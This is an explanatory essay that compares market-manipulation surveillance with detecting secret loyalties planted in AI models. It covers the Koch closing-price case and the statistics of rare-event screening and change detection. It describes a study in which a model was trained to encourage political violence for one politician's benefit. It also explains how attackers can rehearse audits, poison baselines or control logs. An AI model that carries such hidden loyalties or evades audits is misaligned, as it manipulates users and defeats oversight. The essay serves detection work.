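# Continuous surveillance for unknown manipulation in financial markets and deployed AI models

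## What surveillance looks for in markets and in models

Market surveillance is the continuous checking of orders, trades and prices for signs of manipulation. Auditors and forensic accountants do similar work on company accounts. People in both fields know some schemes well, but they also have to look for schemes that nobody has described yet. AI developers and the outside auditors who examine their models now face a comparable job. They want to know whether somebody has covertly trained or configured a model to favour a particular person, group, product or cause, and they may not know which one.

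Donald Koch was an American investment adviser who bought shares in small community banks for his clients. Shares in one of those banks, High Country Bancorp, did not trade on 212 of the 252 trading days in 2009. On 30 September that year, the last day of the quarter, the best bid for the stock was $11.71 and the lowest asking price was $20. Koch asked a trader at his broker how the firm valued shares at the end of the month, and learned that it used the price of the last trade of the day. He then told the trader to move that price "as near to $25 as possible without appearing manipulative". The trader's final purchase, 400 shares at $23.50, set the closing price. These facts come from *In the Matter of Donald L. Koch and Koch Asset Management LLC* (2012), a decision by a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Traders call this marking the close.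 It misleads other investors, as the Department of Justice put it in a brief in the same case, because it conveys false information about the stock's price and the demand for it.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) further trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, to favour one politician, but only with certain users. When a user showed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even if that meant sabotage or political violence. They trained it to refuse when a user with similarly extreme views would have helped a different politician. It behaved as an ordinary assistant with everyone else.

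### Manipulation, fraud and intent

In Koch's appeal, *Koch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015), the D.C. Circuit followed the US Supreme Court in defining market manipulation as intentional conduct that deceives investors by controlling or artificially affecting the price of a security. To prove marking the close, the SEC must show that someone traded at or near the close so as to influence the price, and intended to deceive, but it doesn't have to show that the attempt succeeded. On 31 December 2009 Koch's trader tried to lift another bank stock, Cheviot, above $8. The court upheld the finding of manipulation even though somebody else's trade set the close at $7.39.

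Intent matters so much because the trades alone are often ambiguous. The SEC accepted that some of Koch's purchases, taken in isolation, could look like honest attempts to buy a stock that was hard to find. On 30 October the same trader, again buying for Koch, took High Country from an asking price of $14.00 to a close of $19.75. The SEC charged Koch over that day too, but the judge found manipulation only on 30 September and 31 December, the dates for which Koch's explicit instructions survived in e-mails or recorded calls. UK law places more emphasis on effect. It also covers trades that are likely to give a misleading signal or fix a price at an abnormal level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice.

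Accounting manipulation is the deliberate misstatement of a company's accounts to mislead the people who rely on them. Auditors treat it as a kind of fraud, which here too depends on intent. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, a misstatement is fraud if it is intentional and error otherwise. The auditor must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud, but does not decide whether fraud has legally occurred. The company's management and board remain primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud.

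Financial markets have several overlapping layers of surveillance. Exchanges monitor their own trading, and brokers and banks must monitor their customers and their own desks. But Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists brokers whose systems could not detect marking the close, or whose alert thresholds did not suit the securities they traded. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, also runs its own surveillance. According to its *Key Statistics*, it processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024 and sent 1,369 market abuse referrals that year to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement.

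### Preferences planted in models

A covertly inserted preference is an undisclosed tendency, deliberately put into a model, to favour some person, group, product or cause. A secret loyalty is a covertly inserted preference that serves one particular actor, called the principal. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, give a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals. They distinguish secret loyalties from loyalties that a developer declares openly, for instance in a published specification of how the model should behave, because the public and the market can respond to declared loyalties.

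The activation condition is the set of circumstances in which the preference shows. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow secret loyalty statistically. Write P for the probability that a response from the unaltered model favours the principal A, P′ for the same probability in the altered model, and c for the activation condition. Then:

P′(favours A | c) > P(favours A | c), but P′(favours A | not c) ≈ P(favours A | not c)

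The second half of that line makes the manipulation hard to find, because an auditor who never brings about c sees two models that behave alike.

A standard backdoor is simpler because it ties a fixed trigger, such as a particular string of characters, to an output the attacker chose in advance. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, describes two ways secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously assessing context for itself. Action breadth runs from one pre-specified action to whatever actions the model selects by its own judgement. A password that releases one scripted reply is narrow on both, while a model that assesses every conversation for chances to help its principal, and chooses how to do so each time, is broad on both. The model that favoured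 one politician falls in between, because its activation depended on the meaning of the conversation but its action was always encouragement.

Broad activation makes a preference easier to detect because it has more chances to leave a statistical trace in ordinary use, but broad action makes detection harder by removing the fixed output that a simple filter could search for.

Models also pick up biases that nobody intended. The online essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes the origin of a motivation from its content. A laboratory employee who tampers with training data to make a model loyal to himself and an extremist who poisons the data to spread an ideology both insert a preference on purpose, though only the employee's is a loyalty. A badly designed reward could also produce loyalty to a chief executive by accident, and the essay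 suggests that something like this may explain why xAI's Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. Conversations with a model may not reveal whether a bias was deliberate or accidental. However, deliberate insertion has to happen through training, where it can leave traces in logs, data and the history of code changes. Those records can help show intent, much as Koch's e-mails did for his trades.

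### What the watcher does not know

"Unknown" manipulation can mean that the watcher does not know the pattern, the beneficiary, the timing, or all three. An exchange that screens for marking the close knows the pattern and the time of day, but not which trader, stock or date to expect. With a new kind of scheme, it does not know the pattern either.

With a model, the missing pattern is the form the favouritism takes, the missing beneficiary is the principal, and the missing timing is the activation condition. Lamerton and Roger tested auditors with five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the principal and the activation condition. The beneficiary may be the easiest of the three to narrow down. The essay on schemer motivations points out that the plausible principals form a short list of laboratory employees, government officials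 and others in the supply chain, so an auditor can test for them one by one. This is harder if the planted preference serves a product or a cause, because there are far more candidates. No similar list exists for activation conditions.

### From data to report

Surveillance in both fields goes through much the same stages: data, baseline, alert, first review, investigation and report. In Koch's case, the data were the orders, trades and quotes in High Country stock. The baseline, a model of normal behaviour, could be very simple. The stock did not trade at all on most days, and Koch usually tried to buy as close to the bid as he could. A purchase above the asking price in the last minutes of a quarter stands out against that baseline, especially because Koch's orders made up all of that day's volume.

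An alert is an automatic flag that a case departs from the baseline or matches a rule. According to *Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2012), exchanges and regulators use computer systems that follow price and volume in real time and flag whatever crosses the thresholds each surveillance department sets for itself.

Koch's broker, Huntleigh Securities, began its review after an investigator at the exchange NYSE Arca wrote to ask about his trading and the firm's safeguards against marking the close. The firm's compliance director asked Koch, who said he had been using up spare cash in a client's account. Huntleigh did not accept this explanation. It fired the trader in February 2010 and later dropped Koch as a client. The SEC then opened its own investigation and brought charges in April 2011. The court of appeals upheld most of the resulting order in July 2015, almost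 six years after the first trade. In the UK and the EU, a firm that reasonably suspects abuse must send its regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). Escalation is the general term for the steps people take to close, investigate, report or act on an alert.

Investigations also uncover attempted manipulation that no alert caught. Huntleigh's review concerned High Country, but the SEC's case also included Cheviot and a third bank, Carver. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš call this indirect detection. It matters most for failed attempts like the one in Cheviot, which may not produce an unusual closing price for a computer to flag.

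The same stages fit the model that favoured one politician. The data would be its conversations, and the baseline would be an earlier version of the model or the same model's answers about other politicians. An alert might come from a second model that reads transcripts and flags encouragement of violence. A reviewer could then repeat the flagged conversation with another politician's name. If the responses differed by politician, investigators would examine the training data and the change history, and the developer would have to decide whom to tell. The investigators might begin with a black-box audit, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and go on to a white-box audit, which also examines its weights or internal activations.

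### Counting hits and false alarms

A screen is a statistical test run over many firms, traders, days or conversations to pick out those worth investigating. A useful starting point for judging a screen is prevalence, the share of cases that are truly manipulated. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that closing prices are manipulated on about 1.1% of stock-days (one stock on one trading day). The table applies an invented screen to 100,000 stock-days with that prevalence.

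| | Manipulated | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 880 | 4,945 | 5,825 |
| Not flagged | 220 | 93,955 | 94,175 |
| Total | 1,100 | 98,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of manipulated cases that the screen flags, here 880 of 1,100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 4,945 of 98,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are manipulated, 880 of 5,825, or about 15%.

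The 1.1% is an estimate, since nobody can count manipulation that went unnoticed. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš started from 184 prosecuted instances on four US and Canadian exchanges, drawn from only eight legal cases, and modelled manipulation and its detection jointly. Their result depends on the assumption that hidden manipulation shares some traits with the prosecuted kind. They also estimate that regulators prosecute about 0.4% of manipulation, or four or five of the 1,100 cases in the table. Prosecutions are rare partly because intent is hard to prove.

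For models, prevalence can mean either the share of models that carry a planted preference or the share of one model's conversations in which the preference shows. A model can carry a preference that appears in only one conversation in a million.

### Where markets and models differ

A market has many traders, each with a separate history and peers for comparison. A widely used model is a single system that may talk to millions of people. A preference trained into it is present in every copy, so one solid finding applies to all of them. The online essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* makes the related point that defenders need to catch a loyalty only once per principal. It adds that secret loyalties at different AI companies should be uncorrelated, which would let auditors check one company's model against another's. This works only if the same attacker has not compromised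 both.

Market manipulation usually produces a profit that investigators can trace. In another closing-price case, the FSA, then the UK regulator, ordered Stefan Chaligné to give up a benefit of €362,950 and pay a further £900,000 (*Final Notice*, 2013). But the SEC's judge put Koch's ill-gotten gains at only $4,169.78, and Koch seems to have cared mainly about how his clients' accounts looked online. A model that nudges users towards a politician may produce no payment, and then investigators have no profit to trace back to the culprit.

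A large advantage of investigating models is that an auditor can run one again on the same input and change only one name. Nobody can replay 30 September 2009 without Koch's orders to see where High Country would have closed. Lamerton and Roger's controls work this way, using conversations that have the right politician and the wrong condition, or the reverse. The auditor needs many repetitions because responses vary from run to run, and the comparison can reveal manipulation only if the input meets the activation condition.

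Attackers can use the same property. Someone who knows which audits a model will face can run them in private and retrain the model until it passes, whereas a trader has to try a new scheme in a market that others are watching.

The suspect may also run the monitoring. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk for inserting secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. Such leaders could also control the logs and the staff who read them. Auditors face a milder form of this problem. According to the IAASB's standard, they are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often override the controls. Koch had no authority over the exchange, the broker or the SEC, which were separate organisations.

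## The mathematics of rare events and unspecified patterns

Only about 15% of the alerts from the hypothetical closing-price screen were true. A preference planted in a widely used model can be more than a thousand times rarer than the manipulation in that example, and the share of alerts that are true falls almost in proportion.

Suppose a shopping assistant has 10 million conversations a day and ends each one with a recommendation, and one brand gets 2% of these. Somebody has covertly trained the assistant to favour that brand when the user is buying for a hospital, which happens in 1,000 conversations a day. In those conversations, the brand's share rises from 2% to 10%, or from 20 recommendations to 100. The preference therefore adds 80 recommendations a day, a prevalence of 8 per million conversations. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare quite different tests on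 one case.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

Call the prevalence π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N cases, πN are manipulated, and a screen flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are innocent, and the screen flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is therefore:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. It is often easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that an alert is true = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

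Suppose the developer of the shopping assistant runs an AI judge, a second model that reads every conversation and flags suspicious ones. The judge has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Each day it produces 64 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,560 is true. At five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 8,300 hours, which would require more than a thousand people working eight-hour days.

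Better recall hardly improves precision. Even if the judge caught all 80 cases, only one in 1,250 alerts would be true. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision tenfold, but only to 0.6%. For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 6 in a million.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real. With 70% recall, 58% still would be. He concluded that the false positive rate limits such a system much more than recall does.

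Axelsson wanted at least half of all alarms to be true. He had no experiments on intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. He thought most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. When he compared published test results with his target, anomaly detectors, which flag whatever departs from normal, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known attacks, came close to the target, but their recall fell sharply on previously unseen attacks. Those systems are a quarter of a century old, but the difficulty is still relevant because a search for unknown manipulation has to rely partly on anomaly detection.

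Using several judges in sequence could help. If a second judge had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 51 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones would remain. A third such judge would leave 41 true alerts and 10 false ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a conversation odd enough to mislead one judge may well mislead the next.

A judge's stated confidence also needs correcting for prevalence. Developers often test judges on sets in which half the cases are bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the formula for adjusting a probability to a population with a different prevalence, provided that the two populations differ in no other way. On the balanced set, a score of 99% means the odds that a conversation is bad are 99 to 1. At a prevalence of 8 in a million, the same score means a probability of about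 0.08%.

### When an alert is worth investigating

Low precision does not by itself make an alert worthless. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is manipulated, C the cost of investigating it and L the loss that an investigation would avoid if the case is manipulated. Investigating costs C whatever the outcome. Closing the alert has an expected cost of pL. So it pays to investigate when pL > C, which means:

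p > C / L

Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is probably legitimate. He supposes that refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, while approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%.

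Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The reviewer's time costs the same whether or not the case turns out to be innocent. Counting that cost only for innocent cases, on the grounds that a correct alert has no cost, changes the threshold to C / (C + L). The change is small when L is much larger than C, but considerable otherwise.

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each five-minute review of the shopping assistant costs $5. At the judge's precision, reviewing alerts pays only if each true alert prevents a loss of more than about $7,800. A hospital that buys a slightly worse brand of gloves probably loses less than that, but the harm could be greater when a model encourages a user towards violence.

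L also depends on what reviewers have already found. Once one confirmed case has exposed the preference, finding the other 63 true alerts that day adds much less. The developer could therefore review a random sample of the day's alerts. A sample of about 4,600 would take 380 hours to review and have a 95% chance of including at least one true alert. The relevant loss is then the harm from leaving the preference in place.

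This plan may wrongly assume that a reviewer can recognise a true alert by reading it. The brand receives about 200,000 ordinary recommendations a day, and the 80 added by manipulation could read exactly like them. Of the 100 hospital conversations in which the brand is recommended, 20 would have included the recommendation without any manipulation. The judge's assumed 80% recall may be too high for the same reason. A filter that flagged every recommendation of the brand would have 100% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and would do nearly as well as the judge.

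*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a version of this problem in computer security. It points out that acting on every signal is too costly when hackers are a tiny share of users, while ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. It analyses policies that wait before responding so that signals can accumulate. For an AI model, the natural equivalent is to add up the signals from many conversations and test the total.

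### Testing totals

If n conversations each have an independent chance q of ending in a recommendation for the brand, the expected number of recommendations is nq and the standard deviation is the square root of nq(1 − q). The table compares the 80 extra recommendations with this standard deviation in increasingly narrow slices of the traffic, each containing all the hospital buyers.

| Conversations in the slice | Expected recommendations | Standard deviation | 80 extra, in standard deviations |
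|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 (everything) | 200,000 | 443 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 (hospital buyers only) | 20 | 4.4 | 18 |

The preference is clear in the right subset of conversations, even though it cannot be seen in the stream as a whole. A reviewer can detect it by counting recommendations, without judging whether any single conversation was manipulated. A simple program can do the counting with very few errors.

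Collecting data for longer is much less effective than finding the slice. Over many days the signal grows with the number of days and the noise with its square root, so the whole-stream total would take about 275 days to reach three standard deviations. This estimate assumes a constant 2% rate. If the rate varied from day to day by a tenth of a percentage point, because of advertising or the weather, the daily total would swing by 10,000, far more than the signal of 80. The same variation would change the count in the hospital slice by only one recommendation.

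Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives several reasons to doubt the assumption of independence: users adapt to earlier answers, the sources a model consults change, and tools feed their results back into later conversations. Xie recommends treating a deployed model as a process whose outputs depend on its past. For the shopping assistant, this means estimating the daily variation from observed data instead of the formula. If the brand's share among hospital buyers normally moved by a percentage point from day to day, the signal would shrink from 18 standard deviations to about 7, which is still large.

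### Searching without knowing where to look

An auditor who does not know the activation condition has to test many slices of the data. Suppose the developer records 50 countries, 20 types of buyer and 100 product categories. If each field can also be set to "any", there are about 108,000 combinations. With a threshold of three standard deviations, an unmanipulated model would still produce around 135 false alarms per 100,000 slices by chance.

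The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 100,000 slices, each slice is allowed a 5 in 10 million chance of a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations. The hospital slice is well above this threshold. A slice could be about 13 times too broad and still have an even chance of exceeding it.

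The threshold rises slowly as the search widens. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are about 166 million combinations of three, but the threshold rises only to about 6.2. Repeating the original search every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole year, would raise it to about 5.9. The harder problem is including the right slice in the search. The condition in Lamerton and Roger's experiment depended on a user's views, so slicing by country or product category would not have isolated it. A developer would need to label conversations by meaning, and errors in the labels would dilute the signal.

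Small slices also need exact probabilities. In a slice of 1,000 conversations with 20 expected recommendations, a threshold of 4.9 standard deviations is about 42 recommendations. The bell curve understates the chance of reaching that count when the expected number is so small. The true chance is about 9 in a million, which over 100,000 slices gives nearly one false alarm a day instead of the one every 20 days that the bell curve predicts. Raising the threshold to 46 corrects the false alarm rate and still catches the planted preference, which produces 100 recommendations.

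A less strict approach tolerates some false alarms among the flagged slices. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate by ranking slices from least to most probable under chance and relaxing the threshold for each slice down the ranking. The threshold for the first slice is the same as under Bonferroni, but if 50 slices look suspicious, the fiftieth only has to exceed about 4.1 standard deviations. This helps when one preference shows up in many overlapping slices, such as hospital buyers in Germany and hospital buyers of gloves.

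### Detecting a change over time

Somebody may also plant a preference in a deployed model through an update or configuration change. The monitor can then compare each day's readings with those from earlier days. Factories have long used control charts for this kind of comparison. The oldest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the mean. Each alarm depends only on the latest reading, so the chart detects small shifts slowly.

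The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations. Let y be the day's reading, measured in standard deviations from the baseline. The sum S starts at zero, and each day becomes:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + y − k)

The chart raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k at each step pulls S back towards zero while nothing is wrong, and taking the maximum with zero stops it from going negative, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. A second sum with the signs reversed detects decreases.

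The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* runs a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart on 15 readings whose true mean jumps by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading crosses the Shewhart limits. The CUSUM climbs from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, crossing its limit of 5 on the fifth reading after the change.

The usual measure of such a chart is its average run length, the average number of steps until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The chapter gives these values:

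| True shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The best k is half the shift that the monitor is mainly meant to detect. This follows from the general form of CUSUM, which adds up the logarithm of how much more probable each reading is after the change than before it. For a bell curve that moves by δ standard deviations, the logarithm for a reading y is δ(y − δ/2), so k is δ/2. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the proof that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay for the same false-alarm run length, if the readings are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known.

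In the hospital slice, where the shift is 18 standard deviations, either chart would raise an alarm on the first day. CUSUM is useful when the slice is too broad. In a slice of 330,000 conversations that includes the hospital buyers, the 80 extra recommendations amount to a shift of one standard deviation a day, and CUSUM would take about ten days to catch them.

One chart with a false alarm every 465 days is manageable, but a developer who ran 100,000 such charts, one per slice, would get about 215 false alarms a day. Watching only for increases would roughly halve that. To get one a day, each chart would need a run length of 100,000 days. Halme and Koivunen give the shortest possible delay, when false alarms are rare, as the natural logarithm of the run length divided by a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. For a shift of one standard deviation that measure is 0.5, so the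 delay rises from about 12 days to about 23. (The first figure is slightly above the table's 10 because the formula is approximate.) Reducing false alarms more than two hundredfold thus roughly doubles the delay, which is worthwhile unless the harm builds up quickly.

Even then, an alarm may be weak evidence of a change. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any procedure with a finite run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If nothing has changed, a false alarm will eventually occur, and anyone who stops and reports then will report only false findings. A longer run length delays that report but does not make it more accurate.

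A proposed measure called error over patience divides the error by the expected length of monitoring. A team that expects to monitor for 100 days and accepts a 5% false discovery rate over that time would set the limit at 0.0005 a day. The first false alarm across all the charts would then take at least 2,000 days on average. The proposed procedures keep to the limit whatever rule the team uses to decide when to stop, which suits surveillance because people tend to report when something catches their eye.

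All these run lengths assume that the baseline is known exactly, but in practice it is an estimate from a reference period. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) discusses this problem for factories and cites recommendations ranging from about 300 reference observations for an uncorrected chart to about 40 with a statistical correction, though both numbers apply only to one particular chart and standard of accuracy. If the developer of the shopping assistant used 30 days, the estimated mean would typically be off by 0.18 standard deviations. Among 100,000 charts, about 600 would start with a mean that was off by at least half a standard deviation, and each of those would raise a false alarm at least every 38 days on average.

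The AI judge that raises the alerts can also drift. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation results, notes that a company may change the model behind a commercial judge without notice. The system therefore records the judge's identity and alert rate at every run and checks both for changes. For the shopping assistant, a rise in the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would add 10,000 false alerts a day, compared with 64 true ones.

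### A named change and any change

The less an auditor specifies in advance, the stronger the evidence has to be. An auditor who already suspects hospital buyers tests only one slice, so a deviation of 1.6 standard deviations is enough at a 5% error rate. Searching all 100,000 slices for the most extreme one requires 4.9 standard deviations at the same error rate.

An auditor could also test whether anything has changed at all by squaring the deviation in every slice and adding up the results. If the slices are independent and nothing has changed, this sum averages 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 447. The hospital slice's deviation of about 18 standard deviations is obvious on its own, but it adds only about 326 to the sum, which is well within normal variation. A change confined to one slice would have to reach about 27 standard deviations for this test to detect it, because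 the other 99,999 slices add so much noise.

The sum does better when a preference is spread thinly. If every slice shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, the sum would rise by 1,000 and cross the threshold, although no individual slice would look unusual. Halme and Koivunen found the same pattern in simulations with 100 data streams, where methods designed for a few affected streams were fastest when only one changed and lost their advantage as the change spread. They suggest running one of these methods alongside one designed for widespread changes. A narrow secret loyalty resembles a change in one stream, while a slight tilt towards one company in every answer resembles a change across many.

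When the size of the change in each of K streams is unknown, a lower bound on the detection delay adds a term of (K/2) × log log γ to the usual log γ, where γ is the run length. With 100 streams and a run length of 100,000, the usual term is about 11.5 and the extra one about 122. The formula is an approximation for very long run lengths, but it suggests that not knowing the pattern can add far more delay than guarding against false alarms does.

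Some monitors of commercial models test whether the model has changed at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the question as whether the model's parameters are the same now as at the start. Such tests can be very sensitive because they measure the model's response to fixed inputs, but ordinary updates also trigger them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. It set its alarm at 12 standard deviations above the running mean and still concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. Such an alarm gives a developer or auditor a date to investigate but does not show whether the new version favours anyone.

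A test designed for one kind of change can miss another. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes a detector tuned to rising failure rates and tests it on a process whose failure rate falls. Similarly, a chart that counts extra recommendations for one brand would miss a model that favors the brand by disparaging a competitor. Designers of financial surveillance also have to choose between precise tests for known schemes and weak tests for everything else.

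### A baseline that already contains the preference

Every test against past data assumes that those data are free of manipulation. Suppose the shopping assistant already favored the brand at launch. If it recommended the brand to hospital buyers 100 times a day during the reference period and does the same today, the deviation is zero. More data would only make the estimate of the biased baseline more precise, and no choice of k or h would reveal the preference.

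Partial contamination can be nearly as bad. Suppose somebody inserted the preference three days before the end of a 30-day reference period. The average rises from 20 to 28, which does little harm, but the three unusual days inflate the estimated standard deviation from about 4.4 to 25. A later day with 100 recommendations is then only 2.9 standard deviations above normal, just inside the usual limits.

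*Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) explains this effect for factory charts, where a single corrupted value can ruin the sample mean and standard deviation and push the control limits outward. Robust statistics such as the median largely prevent this if most of the reference period is clean. The median of those 30 days would still be close to 20. Milder contamination may also do less damage. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring* simulated corrupting 5% or 10% of the reference data, which raised the estimated normal failure rate only to 10.48 or 10.77, and the detector still worked in that setting. Neither result helps when the whole reference period is contaminated.

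A model could also acquire a preference gradually. Monitors often update their baselines so that legitimate changes do not keep setting off alarms, and Axelsson warned that an attacker could use this to teach a system that his activities were normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrated the problem in simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another. A fixed baseline flagged their ordinary learning as a fault. An updating baseline avoided this and caught an agent that turned hostile abruptly, but largely missed one that did so slowly. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Keeping a fixed baseline as well would at least show how much the model had changed in total, though someone would then have to work out how much of the change was legitimate.

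An accidental failure can make a baseline useless early in a conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well language models track changing quantities, such as budgets and stock levels, over 100-turn conversations. When the models had the full conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns. The main monitor averaged its measurements over 20 turns, so most of the decline had already happened by its first reading. Measures of coherence and stability, which do not require a correct answer, stayed flat or rose as accuracy fell. None of the methods gave a reliable early warning across models.

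When the model's own past behavior is suspect, an auditor could instead compare the brand's share among hospital buyers with its share among other buyers, or with its share in an unrelated model's recommendations. In the example, the difference between 10% and 2% stands out on the first day. But hospitals may have good reasons to prefer that brand, and comparing groups of customers cannot separate those reasons from a planted preference. Swapping the brand names in otherwise identical conversations is a better test, although a model without a planted preference may also treat two brands differently because one is better.

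## Statistical studies that exposed market manipulation nobody had defined

Since the early 1990s, economists using prices and company filings have several times found signs of manipulation that regulators had missed. Most started with no description of a scheme and compared the data with a baseline: a similar market, the same firm at other times, a mathematical regularity, or places where manipulation would be less profitable. The choice of baseline largely determined which innocent explanations a study could rule out.

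### A comparable market

In the early 1990s, NASDAQ stocks traded through dealers. Each dealer posted a bid to buy a stock and a higher asking price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. Dealers quoted prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded NASDAQ stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple and Lotus Development, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as 1/8 or 3/8. If all quotes fall on even eighths, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents.

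Christie and Schultz used comparable stocks on the New York Stock Exchange as a baseline and found that these had more odd-eighth quotes. They also found that trading activity and other known influences on spreads could not account for the gap. They concluded only that they could not reject the hypothesis that dealers were implicitly colluding to keep spreads wide, which is weaker than showing that they were.

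Stronger evidence came after newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) shows that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. The paper also uses individual dealers' quotes to show that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together. Publicity might have embarrassed dealers into dropping a habit they had never agreed on, but it could not have halved their costs overnight, so costs alone could not explain the earlier spreads.

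Investors filed class actions that summer, and the SEC and the Department of Justice opened investigations. As a result of the SEC's inquiry, NASDAQ agreed to new order handling rules, phased in from 20 January 1997, under which its displayed best prices included orders that dealers had placed on rival electronic networks (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003).

Economists continued to disagree about the cause. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) attributed the missing quotes to preference trading, in which brokers send their orders to a chosen dealer whether or not that dealer has posted the best price. A dealer then gains little by quoting a better price. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) examined stocks that moved from NASDAQ to the New York or American exchange. Spreads narrowed at once in the stocks whose dealers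 had avoided odd eighths, but not in the others. If the wide spreads had reflected the cost of dealing in those particular stocks, they should have stayed wide after the move. The result doesn't rule out preference trading, however, because that was a feature of NASDAQ and would also have ended when a stock moved. Barclay was a paid consultant to the investors suing the dealers.

Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, modeled a dealer market with a minimum price step and showed that competition need not push spreads down to cost. Dealers in the model can coordinate by avoiding odd eighths. Nasdaq dealers may therefore have kept spreads wide this way, but we can't tell from quotes alone whether they had an agreement or a shared understanding.

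The same difficulty arose with the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a benchmark for interest on loans and derivatives worldwide. Each day, sixteen banks submitted sealed estimates of their own dollar borrowing costs, and LIBOR was the average of the middle eight. After the *Wall Street Journal* questioned the figures in April and May 2008, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and three co-authors ran screens on the quotes from January 2007 to May 2008. *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012) describes two anomalies from this early research: LIBOR had stayed essentially constant for almost a year, and the banks' individual quotes were nearly identical.

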